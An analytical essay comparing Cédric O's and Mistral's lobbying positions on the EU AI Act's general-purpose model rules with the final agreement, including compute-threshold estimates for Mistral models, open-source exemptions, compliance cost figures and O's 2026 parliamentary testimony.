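# Cédric O's reaction to the AI Act's final compromise on general-purpose AI

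## Cédric O and what he wanted from the AI Act

Cédric O is a French entrepreneur and former digital minister who campaigned in 2023 against strict rules for foundation models in the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many uses. One example is GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. O ran most of his campaign as a co-founder of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that trains foundation models, so the rules he was arguing about would apply to his own company.

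When O testified under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026, the chairman opened by listing his roles. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo, and he advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a Brussels lobby watchdog, criticises his move from ministry to start-up as a conflict of interest.

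He was not opposed to regulation in general. He told the inquiry that as minister he had closed the Brussels negotiations on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two laws on online platforms, and in 2022 he was still calling for more regulation. But he was already worried about European companies before Mistral existed. On 10 February 2022 he presented France's digital priorities to a special committee of the European Parliament, and Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk* reported that France wanted to keep European companies' systems from being crowded out.

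### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and the law would bind all 27 member states, as Gibson Dunn's *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023) explains. The proposal matched duties to risk. It would ban some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive fields such as education or hiring, would face detailed obligations. Most other software would face light duties or none.

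In this scheme, a language model has no risk level of its own. One company's tool for grading exams is a high-risk system, while another company's recipe finder built on the same model has hardly any obligations.

The member states settled their position in December 2022 (European Commission, 2023), days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rise of generative AI then forced lawmakers to scramble to modernise the bill, according to *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023). On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

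Much of that version extended the original design. According to the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023), members added bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. They added systems meant to influence elections and the recommender systems of large social media platforms to the high-risk list. They also made exceptions for research and for AI components under free licences.

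Providers of generative AI systems like ChatGPT would have to disclose that a machine had produced the content, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish detailed summaries of the copyrighted data they had used in training. Developers of foundation models would also have what Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, calls "basically a duty of due diligence". He writes in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that companies would have to show that they had done all they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their training data for bias and lower their environmental impact. O fought the change that would place these obligations on the maker of a model regardless of what anyone later did with it.

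The remaining step was the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission settle the text of an EU law.

### What O said in 2023

O objected before Parliament voted. AI Business, in *France: EU AI Act is 'Excessive,' Harms Innovation*, quoted him as saying that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models. Nothing in Parliament's list forbade anyone to train a language model, so he must have been predicting that compliance would cost too much. But Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*, notes that the obligations would apply to providers based anywhere if people used their systems in the EU. O's claim therefore depends on the burden being heavier for a company a few months old than for OpenAI or Google. That is plausible for fixed compliance costs, though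 the quoted remark includes no figures.

Jean-Noël Barrot, O's successor as digital minister, was making a similar complaint for the French government. He called Parliament's position "excessive" and said Europe urgently needed to develop its own generative models. But he also faulted the bill for leaving out intellectual property, disinformation and privacy, a criticism that does not appear in O's quoted remark.

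The fullest statement bearing O's name is a letter that more than 150 executives sent to the EU institutions on 30 June 2023. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’* (Shin, 2023) lists the heads of Renault and Siemens among them. Vranken names O as one of the letter's three initiators, with René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the venture fund La Famiglia. Corporate Europe Observatory repeats this, but Vranken works there, so the two accounts amount to one source. All three are among the signatories. O signed as a former secretary of state and listed no company, while Mensch and Mistral's two other founding executives, Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, signed for Mistral.

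The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* argued that Parliament's version would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, exposing companies that develop or deploy them to disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. The signatories predicted that innovative firms would then move abroad, investors would pull their money out of European AI, and a "critical productivity gap" would open between Europe and the United States. They gave no estimates for any of these claims. They thought the stakes were high because they expected countries with the most powerful language models to gain a decisive economic advantage and to shape culture as well, as these models replaced search engines and became people's daily assistants.

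They wanted the law instead to state only broad principles within a risk-based approach. A dedicated EU body of experts, in dialogue with business, should put those principles into practice and keep adapting them as the technology and its concrete risks developed. They also wanted Europe to build a common framework with the United States, so that the same binding rules would apply on both sides of the Atlantic.

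The signatories asked for lighter and more flexible law, but they still supported some duties on models. They wrote that three requirements "must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before the introduction of new models. Safety testing before release obliges the developer to act before anyone has put the model to a particular use. So in June 2023 O endorsed at least one rule that applies to the technology itself, which is in tension with the principle he has since defended, that law should regulate only uses.

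By October his tone was more dramatic. In an interview that VentureBeat quoted two months later, he called the Act "a zero or one regulation" for European start-ups like Mistral. Depending on its final shape, he said, "it could kill Mistral, it could allow Mistral to grow", with a large grey zone in between. He did not say in that remark which provision could kill the company. Mistral had sounded calmer in July, when The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023) reported that the company intended to comply fully with the coming Act. The two statements are compatible, since a company can intend to obey a law and still fear its effects, but they were useful to different audiences.

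O told the inquiry in 2026 that the rules he opposed entered the text in September 2023, but he was already objecting to duties on foundation models in June 2023. He most likely meant the idea of a stricter tier for the most powerful models, which negotiators were discussing by the autumn and which became the compute threshold of the final law.

### Mistral's position

Mensch put the company's case in more principled terms than O did. At a conference on 4 October 2023, he described Mistral's models as a tool for developers, "almost as a programming language", and pointed out that people can write both malware and useful software in a programming language. He thought whoever makes the application is responsible for safe distribution. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that Mistral had just released its first model, Mistral 7B, without any moderation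 mechanism, and that the model would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which ChatGPT and its main competitors refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said. He thought the safest method was to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what it may and may not answer. He did accept one responsibility for companies like his, which was to give developers the tools to set those limits.

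In November, Mensch applied the comparison to the bill, arguing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2023). He said that although a criminal might write malware in the programming language C, governments ban the malware and strengthen their networks rather than regulate the language. In his view, foundation models differ from C only in working at a higher level of abstraction, and nothing in their behaviour calls for different treatment.

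Like the programming language C, a model serves many purposes, and its maker cannot foresee most of them. But the comparison is weaker for the example that had embarrassed Mistral. Someone who wants to do harm with C has to have the knowledge and write the program, whereas Mistral 7B gave bomb instructions in answer to a plain question. And when a company publishes a model for anyone to download, users can run it directly, so there may be no application maker to bear the responsibility Mensch wanted to assign.

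Mensch's position also went further than the letter he had signed in June. If the law should leave general-purpose models alone, it is hard to see what would justify requiring a safety test of every new one.

### The French, German and Italian proposal

In November 2023, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be dropped, arguing that they would hurt home-grown companies like Mistral. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a negotiating meeting early in response. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have put the bill's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

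Italy then joined France and Germany in a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments held that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the application. They wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI systems, meaning products that people can put to specific uses, and to treat the underlying models separately. Meyer explains in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) that under this approach the Act's rules would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

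The governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), carrying a Reuters report, likewise described the commitments as voluntary but binding. The mandatory part was narrow. Each developer would have to publish a model card, a data sheet explaining how the model works and its capabilities and limits. The governments said a card might cover, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A European governance body could help draw up guidelines and check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

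The three governments wanted no sanctions at first. After a fixed observation period, the EU could set up a system of sanctions, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency parts of the codes, others had reported the breaches, and the developers had failed to correct them. An analysis of the failures and an impact assessment would also have to come first. The codes were also supposed to protect models against abuse, but the proposal did not provide for sanctions over security failures.

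The governments also opposed "a two-tier approach for foundation models", with a basic set of duties for all models and a stricter set for the most capable. This demand mattered a good deal because negotiators were looking for a compromise based on tiers. Voss rejected the paper within days. He wrote that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". He had a point about the content, since a model card with bias studies and red-teaming results overlaps with what Parliament wanted developers to document. The two sides disagreed more sharply over whether anyone could punish a developer who failed to provide that documentation.

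It is harder to establish how much of this paper was O's work. Vranken credits him with a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation models, and O had access to the government because he and Mensch both sat on its advisory committee on generative AI. But Germany had its own reasons. The German start-up Aleph Alpha was pressing Berlin with the same argument, that the law should regulate applications, not models.

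### The demands

Neither the June letter nor the November paper contains any request about open-source models, although Mistral was building its reputation on them. The demands that O, Mistral and the three governments did make in public are these:

1. O alone asked for a law under which European companies could still develop large language models and Mistral could grow.
2. O and his co-signatories, Mensch among them, asked for broad principles in the law, with an expert EU body to work out and update the details.
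3. The same signatories opposed heavy regulation of foundation models regardless of use, but accepted a duty of care, labelling and safety tests before release.
4. They also wanted binding rules in common with the United States.
5. Mistral, through Mensch, wanted the law to regulate uses and leave models alone, with responsibility for safety on the makers of applications.
6. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct and compulsory model cards in place of "un-tested norms" for foundation models.
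7. The three governments rejected a stricter tier for the most capable models.
8. They wanted no sanctions at the start, and later ones only for repeated and uncorrected breaches of transparency commitments.

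## What the December 2023 agreement required, compared with his demands

The final trilogue opened on 6 December 2023. Negotiators settled the rules on foundation models by the next day, Agence Europe reported, and agreed on the whole deal on 8 December. The agreement imposed binding duties on companies that make models. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" over the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted. However, much of what Parliament had wanted from every foundation model ended up applying only to the very largest, and Mistral had published nothing near that size.

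The law calls these models general-purpose AI models. They can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The definition contains no numerical threshold, but the Commission added an indicative one in guidelines of July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts if its training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model below the threshold can still count, and one above it may not if it does only one job, such as forecasting the weather.

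### Duties on every general-purpose model

O's letter had opposed heavy regulation of models regardless of use, and Mensch and the three governments had gone further. The agreement instead put four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and they now stand in Article 53. Under the consolidated text of July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and hand it over if national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, ask for it;
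- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rights holders keep their works out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

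The first two duties overlap with the governments' model card but are less demanding in one respect, because the governments wanted developers to publish the card, whereas the documentation under Article 53 goes only to authorities and business customers. The copyright policy and the training summary went beyond the card, but they were not simply a defeat for Paris, since Barrot had complained in June 2023 that the bill left out intellectual property.

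*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early legal analysis of the deal, reports that Parliament's version would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have had to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. The negotiators dropped all these requirements for ordinary models.

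In his letter, O had accepted compulsory safety tests before release. Article 53 requires a company to document its tests but not to run any particular one. Oddly, the law therefore requires less of a model like Mistral 7B than O had accepted.

Mensch's principle fared worse, because the duties in Article 53 apply once a company puts a model on the market, whatever anyone later does with it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that this does not break with the original design, because in its 2021 proposal the Commission already expected suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them. Mensch's position also presents a practical difficulty, because application makers who must answer for safety need to know what the model can and cannot do, and they depend on its developer for much of that information.

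France itself had brought general-purpose AI into the Council's draft by adding a new title on it during its Council presidency in the first half of 2022, when O was digital minister for most of the period. The title's obligations applied only where a system served a high-risk purpose. This was consistent with France's later argument for regulating uses, but the final Article 53 is inconsistent with that argument.

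O's letter also asked for broad principles in the law and an expert EU body to work out the details. The agreement created much of the institutional structure he wanted. The Commission can amend the annexes that specify the documentation, the AI Office supervises the rules, and a scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. But the duty to publish a training summary on an official template is much more specific than a broad principle.

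### The systemic-risk tier

The three governments had rejected any stricter tier for the most capable models, but the Act created one for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

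The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, so a company planning a big enough training run may have to report before the run is over. The provider may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps the systemic-risk label if the Commission rejects the arguments. The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it current.

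The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria it must consider, listed in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of computing. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that a model is also presumed to have a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A company selling mainly to businesses could reach that figure without an enormous training run. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons. This power seems to be a low priority for now. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, February 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had put off further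 rules on the criteria.

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties to those that Article 53 places on providers in this tier. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. This last duty makes cybersecurity a legal obligation, whereas the governments' codes would have carried no sanctions for security failures.

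O knew this structure well. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the two tiers to the Digital Services Act, which sets basic duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for very large platforms. It traces the right to contest the label to the Digital Markets Act. O says that, as minister, he closed the Brussels negotiations on both laws.

### Calculating the threshold

The 10^25 figure is a total, not a speed, although Agence Europe described it as a measure of computing speed. Companies often keep their totals secret, but outsiders can estimate them with a standard approximation:

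training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

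A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. With the same data, a model of 123 billion parameters takes about 1.1 × 10^25 and crosses it. Some models, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for them the formula counts only these active parameters. The amount of data at which a model reaches 10^25 operations falls as the model grows:

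| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations |
|---|---|
| 7 billion (Mistral 7B) | about 240 trillion |
| 41 billion (Mistral Large 3) | about 41 trillion |
| 52 billion (Mistral Large 4) | about 32 trillion |
| 70 billion | about 24 trillion |
| 123 billion | about 14 trillion |

The choice of compute threshold mattered a great deal to Mistral. During the trilogue, the negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. A model the size of Mistral 7B passes 10^21 after training on about 24 billion tokens, a very small amount of data for a language model, so the lowest option would have put the company's first release in the stricter tier. The governments failed to prevent a second tier, but the negotiators chose 10^25, which was high enough to keep Mistral out of it for the time being.

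### Which models exceed it

In December 2023 hardly any model met the compute threshold. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* assumes that it captured GPT-4 and names no other model. Other accounts added Gemini, which Google announced on the day the final trilogue opened, and sometimes one or two more. These were estimates, since neither OpenAI nor Google had published its training compute. A year later, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said the models with systemic risk came from "a handful of companies".

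In Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the drafters called this an initial threshold and expected it to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improved. But the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and the compute used to train Mistral's models has grown towards it.

Mistral Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*. If those chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, they would need a little over three months to perform 10^25 operations. Without the length of the run or the number of tokens, we can't tell whether training Large 3 took more than 10^25 operations.

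The case is stronger for Mistral Large 4, which launched in October 2026. Mistral says the model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the figure of 52 billion also counts the layers that convert text into numbers and back. The choice of figure hardly matters, because the model would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens using 49 billion and 32 trillion using 52 billion.

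A second way to estimate compute is to multiply the capacity of the chips by the time they ran. Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training lasted roughly two months. To perform 10^25 operations in 60 days, each chip would have to average about 510 trillion a second. Nvidia rates these chips at roughly 2,500 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, so they would need to sustain about a fifth of their rated speed. Large training runs often do better, so Large 4 has probably exceeded 10^25 operations. The law counts cumulative compute, and Mistral also gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning before publishing the weights at the end of October.

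None of this is an official classification, which depends on a notification from Mistral or a decision by the European Commission. The Commission says it has been in talks with providers of the most advanced models since August 2025 and that most of them have signed the code of practice, but it does not name them. Mistral held back the weights of Large 4 for about three weeks while cybersecurity companies and state authorities tested the model for weaknesses. This resembles the adversarial testing in Article 55, unlike the release of Mistral 7B without any moderation. But a company might do the same for commercial reasons, so the testing is not evidence that Mistral considers itself covered.

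### The open-source exemptions

Neither the June letter nor the governments' paper mentioned open-source models, but the agreement gave them an exemption that suited Mistral's way of releasing models. Article 53(2) frees a provider from the first two duties, the technical documentation and the information for companies building on the model. To qualify, the provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights (the learned parameters) and information on the model's architecture and use.

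The reasoning is that an open model is already fairly transparent. Anyone can download and test it, so a separate file for customers adds less. But the weights do not show whose texts were used in training, which is probably why the copyright policy and the public summary are still required. The duty to cooperate with authorities also remains. Agence Europe therefore overstated the exemption when it reported that open-source models "will be exempt" unless they were systemic or part of a high-risk system. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows that the duty to appoint an EU representative applies only to providers established outside the EU, so it does not apply to Mistral.

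The public summary is a real change for Mistral, whose stated policy was "We do not communicate on our training datasets" when Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. Mistral has since published a summary for Ministral 3 3B, a small model from December 2025, and last updated it on 31 July 2026, according to AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026). The summary, Mistral's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and describes the other public datasets only by type, such as academic or government-produced material. A publisher still could not use it to find out whether a particular book was in the other datasets.

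The exemption does not apply at all to models with systemic risk. The agreement falls between the positions of AI safety researchers, who worried about what people might do with powerful open models, and open-source developers, who stressed the benefits of sharing them. Openness makes a model easier to study, but it does not prevent misuse and in some ways makes misuse easier. Anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards, as Maier points out about Large 4, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The recital on systemic risk accordingly lists release strategies and the removal of guardrails among the factors that affect that risk.

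Large 4 may also fall outside the exemption because of its licence. According to Maier, this is a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and businesses must agree separate commercial terms with Mistral before hosting the model for paying customers. It is doubtful whether such a licence counts as "free and open-source". The boundary is unclear in other cases too, and *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal paper, warns that the treatment of open-source models may create loopholes.

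### Codes, fines and the overall result

The agreement kept the governments' codes but reduced their role. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. Providers that don't follow the code must still show the Commission that they meet their obligations by other means.

The governments had also wanted no sanctions at the start. The deal, as the Council of the EU announced it, included fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act's obligations, with lower caps for small companies and start-ups. Providers of the most advanced models got a year's grace, because their duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it prefers to start with compliance talks, but it does not have to wait for repeated breaches, and it can order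 a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

Binding duties on models are the clearest refusal, since they overrode both Mensch's principle and the governments' plan for self-regulation. The demands that O made or signed himself did better:

| Demand | Made by | Result | In the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for European companies to develop large language models and for Mistral to grow | O | Met | No ban on developing them; Mistral has since trained much larger models |
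| Broad principles, with an expert EU body to work out details | O and co-signatories | Partly met | AI Office, expert panel and amendable annexes, but also specific duties |
| No heavy regulation regardless of use, but a duty of care, labelling and safety tests | O and co-signatories | Partly met | Light duties for most models, with labelling; compulsory adversarial testing only in the systemic-risk tier |
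| Binding rules in common with the United States | O and co-signatories | Refused | No common rules, which the EU could not have adopted alone |
| Regulation of uses, not models | Mensch, for Mistral | Refused | Article 53 binds providers of all general-purpose models |
| Codes of conduct and model cards in place of legal norms | France, Germany, Italy | Partly met | Similar documentation, but as a legal duty; codes only help show compliance |
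| No stricter tier for the most capable models | France, Germany, Italy | Refused | Articles 51, 52 and 55 |
| No sanctions at first, then only for repeated transparency breaches | France, Germany, Italy | Partly met | A year without enforcement, then fines even for a first breach |

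## Cédric O's assessment of the result

Between December 2023 and mid-2024, O does not appear to have publicly assessed the agreement himself. The nearest thing is *AI* (March 2024), a report by the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, the government advisory committee to which he and Mensch both belonged. The report supported the Act's principle of transparency about training data and warned that compliance could become a burden if small companies had to write cumbersome documentation by hand. But the fifteen members gave only their "general approval" to a text that represented a majority view, so we can't treat either point as O's opinion.

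Mensch did comment, telling Le Monde in early 2024 that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", in an interview that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes. He still objected to any rule that would make Mistral disclose business secrets. *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a year later he thought the Act premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state" and not Europe's biggest problem. He was more worried about Europe's fragmented market. In both cases he was judging what his company could tolerate, and he had not given up the principle that lawmakers should regulate uses of AI rather than models, which TIME described him as defending in 2024.

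### The hearing of May 2026

O gave his fullest assessment almost two and a half years after the deal, in testimony to the parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. By then he had founded another French company, with about thirty employees, which adapts other developers' models for education and sells its products directly to parents. He had not prepared an opening statement and admitted he no longer had all the details in mind.

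According to the Assemblée nationale, Cédric O called the original version of the Act "very balanced" and said the law contains very good things. He did not object to its levels of risk. In his view, the philosophy changed when the EU hurriedly decided to regulate large models, which meant regulating a technology itself, rather than its uses, for the first time. He said several times that imposing duties on every model above a certain level of training compute "makes no sense".

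Cédric O's criticism was narrower than in 2023, when he had warned that the Act could kill Mistral. He now said that the rules on powerful models were not a problem for Mistral, because it had raised a lot of money. He said the burden would fall on small companies just starting out in AI, which would have to spend their money on lawyers and compliance staff. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked which articles caused the problem, he could not remember. He did not mention the open-source exemption or the duties on ordinary models that the negotiators had dropped.

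He also regretted the postponement of the rules on high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since moved them to December 2027 for the sensitive fields listed in the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. O said these rules would not benefit his business, but that it was right for them to apply to anyone who puts AI tools in children's hands. He thought some high-risk sectors, including his own, needed tougher rules. This is probably the most credible part of his testimony, since he was arguing against his own commercial interest, though he did not say which obligations he expected to face.

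O told the inquiry that money was the first obstacle behind Europe's weakness in AI, and that even a perfectly favourable environment would not remove it. He placed legislation second, and complained more about its uncertainty than its strictness. A founder may not know whether the law on data protection, digital services or AI takes precedence. O believed that these laws partly contradict one another, but he gave no example.

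### Regulating uses

O's case against the compute threshold rests on three premises:

1. The risks of AI lie in what people use it for.
2. The law should follow risk.
3. The amount of computing used to train a model does not show what people will use it for.

Cédric O therefore thinks the law should not place duties on a model because of its training compute. He gave the examples of the French weather service studying clouds, a laboratory developing medicines, a company offering cat videos and a company making products for children. Only the children's products seemed problematic to him, and the compute threshold cannot distinguish them from the rest.

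Training compute does not measure use. But the weather example is a weak argument against the Act as it stands, because a model that only forecasts the weather falls outside the rules on general-purpose models. If the weather service used another company's general-purpose model, the duties would normally fall on that company.

The premise that risk lies only in uses is more doubtful. Chatelain objected that power determines what you can do. A person who wants to cause harm will get further with a more capable model, so risk depends on capability as well as intention. The European Commission likewise explains the threshold as a way to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities seen so far. Compute is only a rough indicator of capability, and it will become a worse one if developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. That would be a reason to change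 the indicator, but not to ignore capability.

O's best-known argument compares AI to a hammer. He said no regulation covers hammers, but you aren't allowed to hit someone with one. He credited the comparison to Luc Julia, a French computer scientist who sat on the same advisory committee. Chatelain replied that a hammer does not decide where you strike. She then turned to online platforms, whose algorithms choose what people see, and her reply fits those better than a language model, which responds to a user's question. But a developer also shapes how a language model answers. Mistral 7B gave instructions for making a bomb because Mistral had released it without moderation, and a hammer manufacturer has no comparable choice.

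Mensch had described these choices to the same inquiry a day earlier. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that models have "a certain politics", and that deciding how a model should respond to a loaded question is in a sense an editorial matter. He also said that models can choose more or less secure libraries when they write code, that Mistral works continually to make that code safer, and that export controls apply to Mistral's technology because it has both civilian and military uses. Mensch didn't mean this as a criticism of O, and he shares O's preference for regulating uses, but his testimony makes the comparison with a hammer less convincing. Governments already restrict some tools, such as explosives, before anyone misuses them, so the dispute is over whether the most capable models are dangerous enough to justify similar treatment.

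As an alternative, O would accept very strong obligations for companies that work in a risky field or have so many users that they become structurally important. The Digital Services Act singles out large platforms by their number of users. The AI Act already counts a model's business users, but only in addition to the compute threshold. If a user count replaced the threshold, it would come too late to trigger safety tests before release, because a company only learns how many users a model has after releasing it. Users are also hard to count when anyone can download the model and run it privately, as many of Mistral's users do.

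### Acting at the source

The German law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) argued the opposite in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, two days after the deal. He relied on the least-cost avoider principle from law and economics, which holds that the law should make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply responsible for preventing it. Suppose a thousand companies build products on a model with a security flaw. If the law doesn't regulate the model, each company has to find the flaw and fix it, or at least work around it, even though the developer could fix it once for all of them. Hacker concluded that regulating foundation models is efficient and that self-regulation is "inefficient and dangerous".

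Hacker can accept that harm happens when people use AI and that law should follow risk, yet still place a duty on the developer, because the developer may be best placed to prevent that harm. O's premises therefore don't establish his conclusion.

The strength of Hacker's argument depends on the kind of flaw. A developer is well placed to deal with weak cybersecurity or a model that can help with a chemical attack, since these flaws carry over into many products. It can do much less about a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly because an employer has set it up badly. Rules on how AI is used work better for that problem, and the Act has those too.

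Open models complicate the argument further. A developer's fix may not last, since users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. For this reason, Hacker recommended prohibiting the open release of models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the compute threshold. Such a ban would have threatened a central part of Mistral's strategy. Mensch, by contrast, told TIME that he saw no risk at all in open-sourcing models, "only" benefits.

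Hacker was also dissatisfied with the agreement, but for the opposite reasons to O's. He called the minimum duties on ordinary models "extremely toothless" and wanted compulsory red-teaming for all foundation models and a systemic-risk threshold of 10^24 operations. He agreed with O about money, though, and thought the EU should have announced billions of euros for AI research, chips and computing alongside the law.

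### What compliance costs

Hacker argued that model rules would not deter innovation, citing an estimate that compliance costs are roughly 1% of development costs. The estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which the non-profit The Future Society published just before the final trilogue. The analysis compared the cost of complying with Parliament's version, the strictest under discussion, with the investment needed to build a model. Its calculations were approximate, and it recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were then considering.

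| Training compute (operations) | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Several assumptions make the compliance cost high. For a model at 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed that a company would need five extra full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries, which are usually two to three times European ones. Two of the five would be researchers on about €425,000 a year. Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day, and one model in ten would fail its evaluation and have to be evaluated again. Documentation and quality management would add €360,000 whatever the model's size.

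Other assumptions lower the percentage. The calculation adds about €41 million, half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022, to the investment in every model. At 10^24 operations, staff therefore account for two thirds of the investment. The calculation also includes the full purchase price of the chips, although a young company may rent them. If a start-up spent a tenth as much on staff, with everything else unchanged, compliance would make up about 3.4% of the total. Renting the chips would raise the share further, and paying European salaries for the compliance work would lower it.

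O has a point about small companies, because a largely fixed cost is a bigger burden on those that spend less. From the smallest model in the table to the largest, the investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. But a cost of a few per cent is still far from prohibitive, and O gave no figures to counter the estimate.

The final law also requires less of small developers than the version on which the estimate is based. A company that trains a model with less than 10^25 operations does not have to carry out the evaluations or set up the quality management system that make up most of the estimated cost. It must still provide technical documentation if the model is not open-source, for which the estimate uses a European Commission figure of €20,000 to €30,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of the copyright policy and the summary of training content.

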